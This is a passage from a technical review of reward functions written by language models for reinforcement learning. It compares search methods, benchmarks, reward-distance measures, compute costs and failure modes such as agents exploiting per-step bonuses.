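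The system checks that each penalty function runs and that the penalty grows as the violation gets worse. After training, it sends the model the agent's final reward, its cost and violations on a typical day, and a rating of "good" or "bad" based on the number of violations. In the researchers' example, the model tried several forms of penalty, settled on a piecewise polynomial and then adjusted its parameters.

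The researchers trained the agents with soft actor-critic for 500 episodes, using five seeds. They compared the first, an intermediate and the final version of the penalties, and estimated the best possible result with a conventional optimisation program. In the table, violations are the average share of network nodes whose voltage is outside the limits, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

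| Network | Penalties | Operating cost | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | First | 15.04 ± 0.48 | 8.50% ± 4.09 |
| | Intermediate | 14.87 ± 0.21 | 4.39% ± 4.11 |
| | Final | 15.12 ± 0.30 | 0.14% ± 0.13 |
| | Best possible | 11.83 | 0% |
| 69 nodes | First | 25.73 ± 1.02 | 4.53% ± 0.03 |
| | Intermediate | 26.99 ± 2.17 | 3.63% ± 1.80 |
| | Final | 30.38 ± 0.50 | 0.11% ± 0.07 |
| | Best possible | 24.11 | 0% |

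Refinement cut violations by a factor of about 60 on the small network and 40 on the large one. Operating costs barely rose on the small network but rose by 18% on the large one, which the researchers describe as a little higher.

The effect on stability between seeds was mixed. From the first penalties to the final ones, the spread in cost fell on both networks. The spread in violations fell sharply on the small network but more than doubled on the large one. With the first penalties, about 4.5% of the large network's nodes were outside the limits for every seed. The final policies varied a little more but were far safer, so a low spread is useful only if the typical result is good.

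In their drone paper, Cai, Zhang and colleagues credit this study with reducing performance variance by 89.4% compared with conventional fixed-reward methods. The figure doesn't appear in the power paper, and comparing the standard deviations or variances in its results table doesn't produce it. Yang and colleagues also didn't test a conventional fixed penalty. They list several standard kinds, including ones that count violations or grow with the size of the excess, but they compare the model's penalties only with one another. Their experiment shows that feedback improved on the model's first attempt, but not that the result beats a heuristic.

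The prompt stated both safety limits, so the language model didn't have to identify a missing objective. It chose the shape and size of each penalty, which determined how much weight safety had relative to cost. An engineer might have reached a similar result by raising the weight of a simple penalty until the violations stopped.

### Racing without a task score

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward-design system in the video game Gran Turismo 7. The system was given a goal that is hard to put into a formula: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The paper compares the results with GT Sophy, an agent that can outrace top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over time.

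The search has four rounds and uses no task score. In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, a filter keeps five, and the system trains a policy on each with a variant of soft actor-critic. GPT-4.1 compares the policies in pairs, using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers then watches the top-ranked policy and writes a comment for the next round.

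The team ran ten searches and trained new policies on each final reward with three seeds, for as long as GT Sophy was trained. The policies then raced four laps against 19 computer-controlled cars, starting in last place. This final test did require a measure of fair driving, so the researchers recorded how long each car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They moved a car to last place if either time exceeded the highest among five GT Sophy agents, which meant that GT Sophy always passed by definition.

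| Version | Searches with acceptable driving | Searches that beat GT Sophy | Best policy's distance to the leading car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy's distance was 318 metres, and an expert human player's was 549. The generated rewards can therefore match or beat an expert reward that took years of specialist knowledge to develop. However, the method's 243 metres is the best of ten results on the same races, so it probably overstates its performance a little.

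Without the human comments, the number of searches that produced acceptable driving fell from ten to three, a clear difference. The benefit of trying several rewards per round is less certain. The full system beat GT Sophy in three searches, and the version without this feature did so in one. If both versions were equally likely to beat GT Sophy, a result at least this favourable to the full system would still occur about 29% of the time.

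A search also takes a lot of computing. GT Sophy needs about ten days of training on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each of the 20 policies in a search trains for a fifth as long, so one search would take about 40 days on the same equipment, or less if several sets ran in parallel. Only three in ten searches produce a policy that beats GT Sophy.

GPT-4.1 was a reasonable substitute for a human judge. It agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time, while they agreed with one another 79%. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. The filter was less useful. It scores a new reward by how well that reward reproduces the judge's earlier choices, much like CARD's test on stored episodes. The filter needed about 100 comparisons to predict results much better than chance, but each search collected only ten per round.

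Ma and colleagues also tested whether the generated rewards contained new terms or only new weights. They measured how strongly each generated reward correlated with GT Sophy's over a varied set of drives, then adjusted the weights of its terms to maximize the correlation. The correlation rose, but a substantial difference remained, so the language model had done more than reweight the experts' terms.

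The generated rewards differed much less from one another than from GT Sophy's reward. When the researchers adjusted the weights to match a generated reward whose agent had beaten GT Sophy, the average correlation came close to 1. Most of the rewards therefore had the components of a winning reward but the wrong weights. Fitting several weights always raises a correlation somewhat, but the same procedure brought the rewards much less close to GT Sophy's. The result supports tuning the weights separately, as R\* and URDP do.

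This experiment still doesn't show that the experts had missed an objective, because two rewards can use different measurements to encourage the same kind of driving. Similarity to GT Sophy's reward was only weakly correlated with where a policy finished (−0.18), so copying the experts was neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing well.

The system also produced two behaviours that nobody had previously trained in the game, racing in reverse and drifting through corners. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough to produce each behaviour. The study does not measure how quickly agents learned from any of the rewards.

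### What else could explain the gains

Training settings can matter as much as the reward. In *LLM-guided DRL for Multi-tier LEO Satellite Networks with Hybrid FSO/RF Links*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help an agent choose satellites and divide radio capacity among users on the ground. The title may suggest that the model guides the agent through its reward, but the researchers wrote the reward by hand:

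η × data rate − ζ × (1 if the connection switches to another satellite)

The language model instead adjusted settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor during training, so it was neither a reward designer nor offline. The method improved the frequency of switches by 17.69% and the data rate by 0.44% over the same algorithm, TQC, with fixed settings. The researchers also report faster convergence and smaller fluctuations late in training. All their agents used the same reward, so these differences are not evidence about reward design.

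They do show how easily training settings could affect a comparison of rewards. The improvement in switching is larger than the gain from the generated reward in either drone study, although the tasks differ. A hand-written reward that performs worse than another under one group of settings might perform better under a different group, as Booth and colleagues found in their grid world.

*Large language model-enhanced deep reinforcement learning for secure data collection* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that must save energy and keep its data fresh while avoiding eavesdroppers. A language model rewrites the description of the state that the agent receives, designs the reward, and builds a virtual environment for testing the two together before training. The researchers report faster convergence, more stable training and better performance than existing methods.

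An agent that receives a more informative description of its surroundings may learn faster under any reward. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training agents on all four combinations of old and new descriptions with old and new rewards. A gain for the complete system is still useful to someone who plans to adopt all of it, but it can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Small gains also need to be tested with several random seeds. In the satellite routing study, the amount of data delivered under the expert's reward had a standard deviation of 9% of its mean. If energy use in the first drone study varied as much, two single runs on the same reward would differ by about 10% on average, more than the reported 7.2% gain. Energy use may well vary less than that, but it is impossible to know without repeated runs.

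The drone papers also share authors, so they are not independent confirmations. Ruichen Zhang is an author of LLaRA, both drone data-collection studies, the wireless tutorial and the multi-tier satellite study, and several other authors appear on more than one of these papers. Casas and colleagues, who are from a different group, used an expert's reward and ten seeds in their routing study and found no advantage for the generated rewards.

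A comparison with one hand-written reward shows, at best, that this reward left room for improvement within the training time allowed. That is useful to an engineer who has to use it. To show that the added terms matter, the researchers would need to remove them one at a time, retune the remaining weights, and train an agent on the hand-written reward until its performance stops improving.

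## Comparisons of methods under equal budgets

When two papers report different gains, the cause may be the search method or a difference in the language model, the simulator, the training algorithm or the number of rewards tried. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes most of these other differences by running published methods in one program, called BIRD. The program stores each method as a list of settings, such as what the prompt contains and which reward is kept after a round. Methods that share a step also share its code, so a detail such as tie-breaking can't give one of them an advantage.

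### Six methods on 21 tasks

The researchers compared Eureka, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD, RDA and the automated version of REvolve on 21 simulated robot tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. Ten were tabletop tasks from Meta-World, five were simple movement and balance tasks from MuJoCo, and four were care tasks from Assistax, such as feeding a person. The other two were from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid had to walk in one and crawl in the other.

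Each search ran for five rounds and trained one policy on each of eight rewards per round, for a million steps per policy (20 million on Assistax). The researchers ran ten searches per method and task on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and five on the other benchmarks. CARD writes only one reward per round, so its searches trained four policies instead of 40. The researchers tested it only on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

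REvolve was the strongest method overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a margin outside the 95% confidence intervals. These methods search differently (Eureka keeps one reward per round, while RF-Agent searches a tree of all of them), so the choice of search procedure seems to matter less than the papers introducing them suggest.

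RDA judges policies from video, without a task score. Its results were uneven on Assistax and HumanoidBench, and the researchers suspect that video doesn't show what matters there, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient. Outside Meta-World, the methods that rank rewards by a score used the reference reward as that score, but the researchers graded the resulting policies by a separate measure, such as walking speed. A flawed reference reward could therefore distort their rankings, which may partly explain why RDA came out ahead on HumanoidBench.

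The equal budget also differs from the budgets the methods were designed for. The researchers cut Eureka from its usual 16 rewards per round to eight, and RF-Agent from 11 rounds to five, which leaves RF-Agent's tree less time to branch. They reduced REvolve from 13 islands to three, because eight new rewards per round would have left most islands with a single member.

The Meta-World and MuJoCo experiments used PPO at its default settings because a stronger algorithm learns several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Differences between rewards are therefore easier to see with PPO and should be smaller with a stronger algorithm. Even with PPO, the published methods had little room to improve on six of the ten Meta-World tasks.

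### Thirty design choices

To find out which parts of a method matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever each choice applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each and divided every change in score by the baseline's standard deviation on that task, so that results from different tasks could be averaged. Four choices clearly helped:

- **Peak checkpoint.** Grade the saved policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last one.
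- **Summarised feedback.** Give the language model a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task success as the ranking score.** Rank rewards by whether the trained policy completes the task.
- **Four turns of history.** Keep the last four exchanges in the prompt.

With 30 tests and 95% intervals, about one useless choice would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be a false positive.

Selecting the peak checkpoint had the clearest effect, and it addresses instability within a training run. If a policy learns the task and then collapses, a search that evaluates only the final policy will discard a reward that worked. Selecting the peak checkpoint requires no task score, but it assumes that return under the generated reward rises and falls with success. It also doesn't prevent the collapse and only saves the policy from before it.

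Earlier papers present several of the other 26 choices as important: the environment's source code, reward-writing tips, separate islands and feedback on each reward term. Ma and colleagues found that feedback valuable in Eureka, but they used GPT-4 and different tasks, and a newer model may need less help to identify why a reward failed. The lack of a clear benefit does not prove that a choice is useless, because effects varied a lot among the nine tasks. Adding two islands to other methods did not clearly help, so REvolve's lead remains unexplained.

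### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method by changing RDA step by step. They tested 24 versions on the four Meta-World tasks with room for improvement and stopped when one led RDA by 0.21 in success rate. This version, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before it writes the code.
- The search grades the peak checkpoint.
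- The vision-language model that judges the videos gives a continuous score, and does so twice.
- The judge also sees the simulator's state variables.
- The current best reward stays in place until another beats it.

ERA-S is the same method with one setting changed: it ranks rewards by the reference reward instead of the judge's score.

ERA-S ranked first overall across the 21 tasks, and ERA-U ranked second. The ranking compares every search by one method with every search by another on the same task, counts the wins and converts them into ratings. ERA-S beat REvolve and ERA-U beat RDA, in both cases with intervals that don't overlap. It is less clear whether ERA-U beat REvolve, because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* names REvolve as an exception among the methods ERA-U outranked. The ratings also don't reflect the size of a win, so a lead of one percentage point counts as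 much as a lead of fifty. Older methods still had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks where scores differed.

Picking the best of 24 versions by their scores on four tasks inflates the chosen version's score on those tasks. To check for this, the researchers repeated the ranking without the seven tasks they had used during development, and the two recipes still came first and second.

The development runs don't show which addition improved the results. A version close to the final one led RDA by only 0.01, but its searches used 13.5 million steps. The final version used 40 million steps, added the peak checkpoint and no longer ended unpromising training runs early. Any of these three changes could explain the improvement.

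The methods also differ in how they start each policy, which affects the comparison with REvolve. RDA and both ERA recipes start from the best policy found so far, so a policy from the fifth round can have trained for up to five million steps. REvolve trains every policy from scratch for one million steps. The total number of steps is the same, and starting from an earlier policy did not clearly help in the test of 30 choices, but it may account for part of ERA-S's lead. It also leaves open whether the final reward could teach an untrained policy.

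### How far the rankings carry over

Two other studies from 2026 gave every method the same language model and budget, but each also introduced its own method. *R²E* used Qwen3-Max on six Isaac Gym tasks. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) used MiniMax-M2.7 and up to 128 rewards per search on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Its system, ARBO, is an agent that can look up the code and results of every earlier reward before writing the next ones.

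| Comparison | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R\* | Authors' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²E, normalised score | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | – | 2.49 |
| R²E, without the cabinet task | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | – | 1.36 |
| ARBO, success rate | 79.2% | 65.5% | 70.7% | 64.0% | 91.8% |

The second row is recalculated from the scores for each task. As in the RF-Agent and MLREF studies, opening a cabinet accounts for most of the differences, and without it the four methods are close together. (The scores for REvolve actually average 1.97, not the printed 1.85, but the order stays the same.)

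REvolve, the strongest published method in BIRD, is second to last among the methods shown from the ARBO study. Among the older methods, Eureka leads in the ARBO study and RF-Agent leads on Isaac Gym. No single ranking holds in all three settings, and the method introduced in each study comes first there. The ARBO figures are the best scores reached during a search, which luck inflates, and some of the runs ended before using the full budget.

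BIRD did not vary the language model that writes the rewards or the one that judges the videos, so its own ranking may also depend on that choice. Because the benchmarks are public, the models may have seen information about the tasks in training. The study covers only robot control, leaves out specialised methods and does not try to reduce the resources a search uses. It measures the score a search reaches, but not how many steps an agent needs to reach a fixed score with the finished reward.

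### Revision compared with more first drafts

In BIRD, scores improved less with each round. To measure the effect of feedback, the researchers ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with a fixed number of rewards, split into rounds in different ways. For example, 16 rewards can be one round of 16 first drafts with no feedback, four rounds of four, or 16 revisions in a row.

With a budget of 16 rewards, the number of rounds they were divided into made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. Feedback therefore helped on tasks that the first drafts did not already solve. On another hard task, pushing an object, more rounds did worse, but the difference was no larger than the variation between seeds.

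With a budget of 80 rewards, a single round of 80 first drafts did about as well as five rounds of 16. The single round's success rate was 0.01 higher across all ten tasks and 0.04 higher on three hard ones, but both intervals for the difference included zero. Starting with large rounds and ending with small ones, or the reverse, also made little difference.

These results take the best score from any training run in a search, and each reward was used in only one run. This favours the method with the most varied results, which is probably the one that uses only first drafts. Ma and colleagues had found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat 32 first drafts. Both findings can be true if feedback helps when there are few attempts, but a large enough batch of first drafts includes a good reward without it.

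CARD used about a tenth of the environment steps of the other methods and scored lower, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the drop in score as smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. CARD achieved this even though its test on stored episodes worked only on Meta-World and accepted every reward on the MuJoCo tasks.

Returns may diminish partly because most searches discard earlier results. Li, Tan and Wang logged a tree search on seven of the two-handed tasks and found that 77% of 684 rewards neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt. ARBO, which had access to the full record, did better after 64 rewards than any other method did by the end of its search. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the record. A longer history also helped in BIRD.

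Better memory helped most on hard tasks. When ARBO and the other methods designed rewards for traffic lights, where the simulator reports delays at every step, they all reached nearly the same final performance. On a power-grid task with much sparser feedback, most of the other methods did not complete a single test scenario.

### Do revisions move closer to the reference reward?

A search might improve policies by gradually rediscovering the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. Testing this requires comparing the search's reward functions directly with the designers' reward function. Comparing raw values can mislead, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change them without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores both changes.

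The first step removes shaping. It replaces the reward R for moving from state s to s′ by action a with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capitals S, S′ and A stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel it exactly, so a reward consisting only of shaping becomes zero everywhere.

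The second step removes scale. It takes a sample of transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

For Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method, BIRD measured the distance between each round's best reward and the hand-written reference reward. On Meta-World, Eureka, RDA and CARD averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The Gran Turismo method was at about 0.3, and random rewards were at 0.65. On MuJoCo, the methods were between 0.3 and 0.45. The generated rewards were therefore much closer to the hand-written ones than random rewards were.

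Revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, their average distance from it rose slightly for every method over five rounds. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly because its first rewards for two tasks were barely better than random. Rewards closer to the reference did not train better policies either, as the correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo.

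EPIC distance reveals little about training, partly because it ignores shaping by design. A sparse reward and the same reward with an excellent shaping potential added have a distance of zero, although one may train far better than the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much the best policy for one reward can lose under the other, but the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.2, it is at least 320 times the typical reward per step, while no policy can earn a discounted return of more than 100 times the largest reward.

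The result also depends on which transitions the researchers sample. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad range, whereas BIRD's researchers took theirs from policies that already perform the task well. Two reward functions can give similar results on those transitions but differ on the clumsy movements of an untrained robot. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that the first step pairs states at random, so it may evaluate reward functions on impossible transitions, such as a cube jumping from the table to the ceiling in one step.

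The reference reward is itself a heuristic, so moving away from it is not necessarily a fault. BIRD's human ratings showed that some policies with a high reference reward moved in undesirable ways.

### When a search pays for itself

A faster-learning reward saves steps each time someone uses it, but the search for it costs steps first. A BIRD search trains 40 policies for a million steps each. Suppose that the reward it finds lets later agents learn a task in half a million steps instead of a million. The number of later training runs needed to repay the search is then

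40 × 1,000,000 / 500,000 = 80

Studies seldom measure how many training steps a generated reward saves, so the figure of half a million is an assumption, and a generous one. If the reward saved a tenth of the steps in each run, it would have to be used in 400 runs to make up for the steps spent designing it.

The less compute a search uses, the more easily the resulting reward can make up for it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which covers teams of cooperating agents, limits each search to the equivalent of six full training runs. In MLREF, Liu and colleagues instead shortened the search runs, training policies for 3,000 epochs during the search and 20,000 for the final test. The 81 search runs therefore took about as much training as 12 full ones.

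| Search | Cost in full training runs | Uses needed if each saves half a run |
|---|---|---|
| Most methods in BIRD | 40 | 80 |
| MLREF | 12.2 | 25 |
| Incentive-aware design | 6 | 12 |
| CARD in BIRD | 4 | 8 |

However, short training runs favour rewards that produce early progress, and may eliminate one that would have led to a better policy by the end of full training.

Counting only training steps leaves out the main reasons to run a reward search. One is that no available reward works. On the two-handed tasks in the ARBO study, agents trained with success as the reward completed the task 1.4% of the time on average. If nobody can write a better reward by hand, the benefit of a successful search is solving the task at all. Another reason is that a search can produce a better policy. A power company that will use a policy for years may be willing to pay for 40 training runs to lower its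 costs slightly.

Engineers who write rewards by hand also use training runs. If an engineer would need ten attempts, the search needs only 30 more runs, which 60 later uses would offset. The engineer's time may also cost more than the computer's. The totals in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* imply that a Meta-World search took about six hours on eight virtual processors and a HumanoidBench search about a day on one H200 graphics processor. Li, Tan and Wang describe slower tasks, where a single training run takes hours and a search takes hundreds of hours.

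A reward search is hardest to justify when a hand-written reward already works and the user needs only one policy, because training on that reward would take a fortieth of the steps the search takes.

### Redesigning more than the reward

All the searches described so far leave the agent's observations unchanged. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) test that choice in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. Their system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two programs together, one that computes the reward and one that converts the simulator's raw state into the observations that the policy receives. Each search tries 30 pairs of programs and trains three policies on each pair. For comparison, they also ran searches that could change only the reward or only the observations.

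Three of the five tasks take place in a grid world, where an agent has to pick up or arrange objects. The default observation lists nearby squares but doesn't directly state where one object is relative to another. This makes it hard for the agent to work out what to do, and no reward can make up for that. When LIMEN could change only the reward, agents succeeded 19% of the time on the medium task and 1% on the hard one. When it could also change the observation, they reached 99% and 85%.

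A robot arm tracking a moving point showed the opposite pattern. Changing only the observations gave 0% success, and changing only the reward gave 70%. Changing both gave 45%, possibly because the language model wrote needlessly long observations. Searching over both therefore isn't always best when attempts are limited.

The five main results come from one search per task. When the researchers repeated the grid-world searches with five seeds, every search on the easy and medium tasks did well. On the hard task, two searches reached about 70% or more and three stayed below 10%. The 85% result comes from one of the two successful searches.

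Jaswal and colleagues also retrained agents with the finished programs under changed conditions, which helps show whether a reward can be reused often enough to justify the budget spent designing it. For a balancing four-legged robot, success fell from 50% to 18% when the pushes were twice as strong. For the arm, it fell from 54% to 45% when the point moved faster. Those conditions are harder under any reward, so without a hand-written reward for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the fall the generated programs caused.

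Some movements may be easier to show the agent than to describe in a formula. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboForge, in which GPT-6 Astra first writes a reference motion, a sequence of poses for the robot to imitate. The agent receives reward for following this motion. After training, GPT-6 Astra examines the policy's behaviour and can revise the motion, the reward or both.

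The researchers tested the method on four robots and 19 tasks, including a bow, a "sad walk" and a handstand. They compared it with a Eureka-style search that could revise only the reward, a version that kept its first motion and reward, and GPT-6 Astra given no instructions on which approach to use. Fifty-seven people rated videos of the final policies from 1 to 5.

| Method | Maximum training per task (PPO iterations) | Average rating |
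|---|---|---|
| Reward only, Eureka style | 9,000 | 2.10 |
| Reference motion, no revision | 3,000 | 3.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, free choice of approach | 9,000 | 3.61 |
| RoboForge | 9,000 | 3.97 |

An unrevised reference motion beat the reward-only search with a third of the search's training budget. Revising the motion added 0.37 points, mostly where the first attempt had gone badly. In one case, a four-legged robot could not manage a high-stepping trot that lifted two feet at once. GPT-6 Astra replaced the trot with a gait that lifts one foot at a time, which still matched the instruction and was easier to learn.

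This is weak evidence against reward search in general. The reward-only search trained each policy for 25% fewer iterations than RoboForge did, and it tried only four rewards, in two rounds of two, whereas Eureka normally tries 80 in a single search. The tasks also favour reference motions. A sad walk, for example, is easier to pose than to express as a weighted sum of joint angles. The gap might be much smaller on a task such as lifting a cube, where the result matters more than the style. Still, when GPT-6 Astra was free to choose its approach, it wrote a reference motion for 16 of the 19 tasks.

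## Experiments on why generated rewards fail or vary

A search keeps the reward that worked and discards the rest, so its main result can't explain why the others failed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies the failures directly. In its experiments, a language model wrote a single reward and could revise it up to three times, and a long series of controls tested what the revisions added.

### One draft and up to three revisions

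The researchers trained PPO agents on 13 tasks. Nine come from MiniGrid, whose tasks take place in small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares and gets a reward only for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. The other four tasks use simulated robots. Two involve reaching for a target, and two involve running or hopping.

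Agents trained under five conditions: the task's own reward, a one-shot reward from Claude Haiku 4.5, a refined version of such a reward, a hand-written reward, and a general bonus for seeing unfamiliar states. To refine a reward, the researchers trained an agent on it for 500 episodes. Haiku then rewrote the reward after receiving the code, the success rate, the average return and a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. After at most three of these test runs, a new agent trained on the last version for 3,000 episodes, as in the other conditions.

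The table shows success rates in percent over the last 100 episodes, with standard deviations across ten seeds. Each seed had its own generated reward, so the standard deviations reflect both differences between the rewards and randomness in training.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
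| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 64.3 ± 32.6 | 88.8 ± 16.7 | 63.6 ± 15.2 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the ten success rates from one-shot rewards averaged 58%, with a standard deviation close to the maximum possible for that average, about 50 points. With most of these rewards, therefore, agents learned the task either almost completely or hardly at all. On the smaller DoorKey, agents didn't need generated rewards, and one-shot rewards made them perform worse on average.

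On LavaGap, where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, refined rewards helped, but one-shot and hand-written ones did not. On FourRooms, every added reward lowered the success rate. The researchers suspect that the intermediate bonuses interfered with exploring the rooms. Success rates on two other grid tasks stayed below 1% under all conditions.

Generated rewards helped less on the robot tasks. One-shot rewards raised success on one reaching task from 65% to 77%, and refined rewards did no better. On the running and hopping tasks, no generated reward clearly beat the default.

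### How the rewards failed

One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 caused what the researchers call reward flooding. It gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles collecting this bonus, which at γ = 0.99 can be worth twice as much as the goal. The agent succeeded only about 5% of the time.

The other common failure was a misunderstanding of the simulator. MiniGrid numbers its actions: 0 means turn left, 1 means turn right and 2 means move forward. Haiku sometimes wrote code as if these numbers were compass directions, or used variables that didn't exist. In a few cases the bonuses were too small to make a difference. Misunderstandings caused most failures in the grid worlds, and flooding caused most failures in the robot tasks. The researchers classified the failures themselves, although a separate language model largely reproduced their labels for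 the two common types.

Hounwanou and colleagues recommend using a potential function or justifying its absence. A potential function would have stopped the agent from gaining reward by walking in circles, but it would only have limited the harm from a misread variable.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses simple warnings. If the average return in a test run is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, Haiku receives a warning about reward hacking. If the average return is below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of episodes succeed, Haiku receives a warning that the shaping is too weak.

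In one DoorKey-8×8 example, Haiku's draft reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step of holding the key. At γ = 0.99, the holding bonus is worth up to 1.0, four times as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the test run. Haiku then replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further across the grid than before, and success rose to 67%. Next, it raised the one-time bonuses and added more rewards for exploring, which brought success to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps. The agent then reached 99%, but it trained for 3,000 episodes instead of 500, so part of the last improvement may come from longer training.

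The same warnings did harm on the running and hopping tasks. Those tasks have no finish line, so the simulator never records a success, even though the return can reach about 2,000. Haiku therefore received a warning about reward hacking after every test run and removed reward terms that had been working. The researchers replaced the warning with one based on whether the return was rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. On the hopping task, longer training helped more than refining the reward. Agents with no added reward scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, while agents with refined rewards scored 472 after a final run of 1,000 episodes.

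### What the revisions added

Refinement used as many as 4,500 episodes, including test runs, so the researchers gave the one-shot rewards the same total. They also varied what Haiku received between attempts. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| How the reward was made | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 3,000 episodes | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One-shot, 4,500 episodes | 57.9 | 54.8 |
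| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Revised from numbers alone | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revised from numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revised from numbers, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6 | 86.7 |

More training did not improve results with the one-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8, which is consistent with the bad rewards reinforcing the wrong behaviour. On KeyCorridor, more training raised success by more than 20 points.

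Asking the language model again with only the success rate and average return helped little on DoorKey-8×8, and on KeyCorridor agents did no better than without reward shaping. Most of the improvement came with the fixed list of warnings, which covers giving bonuses at every step, confusing action numbers with directions, and making bonuses too small. Adding the diagnosis raised the averages by another 10 and 16 points, but the confidence intervals for both increases include zero.

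A fixed list doesn't require feedback, so it could go into the first prompt. The researchers tested this with a longer prompt that fully described the simulator's interface and listed the usual mistakes. They used this prompt to generate both one-shot and refined rewards, and compared the two on both tasks with Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because they made six comparisons, they applied a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. None of the differences met it, and their size varied by task and model. Much of refinement's original lead may therefore come from the poor prompt used for the one-shot rewards.

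The models differed in how reliably they followed the longer prompt. The system rejected none of the 156 rewards from Haiku and Opus 5 but rejected 29 of DeepSeek's 109, mostly because it could not extract the function or because the code imported forbidden modules.

The researchers also compared refinement with choosing from a small population of rewards. Haiku wrote two drafts, the system kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice using only the numbers. Each of the four rewards was tested for 375 episodes and the best was then trained in full, so this method used as many model calls and total episodes as refinement. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with the same prompt. Neither difference is statistically clear, but there is no sign that diagnosing one reward works better than choosing among several.

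The second refinement figure, 46.5%, is far below the 86.7% in the main results. Five other runs of the standard refinement method on KeyCorridor in the study, with three to five seeds each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. Together these reruns average about 50%, roughly what one-shot rewards achieved with 4,500 episodes. The 86.7% result therefore looks lucky. On DoorKey-8×8, the reruns all reached 93% or more.

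One control unintentionally shows how noisy results on KeyCorridor are. When the researchers removed a third warning, for stalled learning, success fell from 71% to 18%. But that warning requires a test run of more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never appear in a run of 500. The two versions were therefore effectively the same method, and the 53-point drop came from chance variation across three seeds. In the same experiment, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%, but that result is equally unreliable.

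### How much of the spread comes from the reward

Let J be the success rate that an agent ends up with, and R the reward function that the language model happens to write. The variance of J then splits into two parts:

Var[J] = Var_R(E[J | R]) + E_R(Var[J | R])

The first part is how much the rewards differ in their average result over many training runs. The second part is the variance between runs on the same reward, averaged over rewards.

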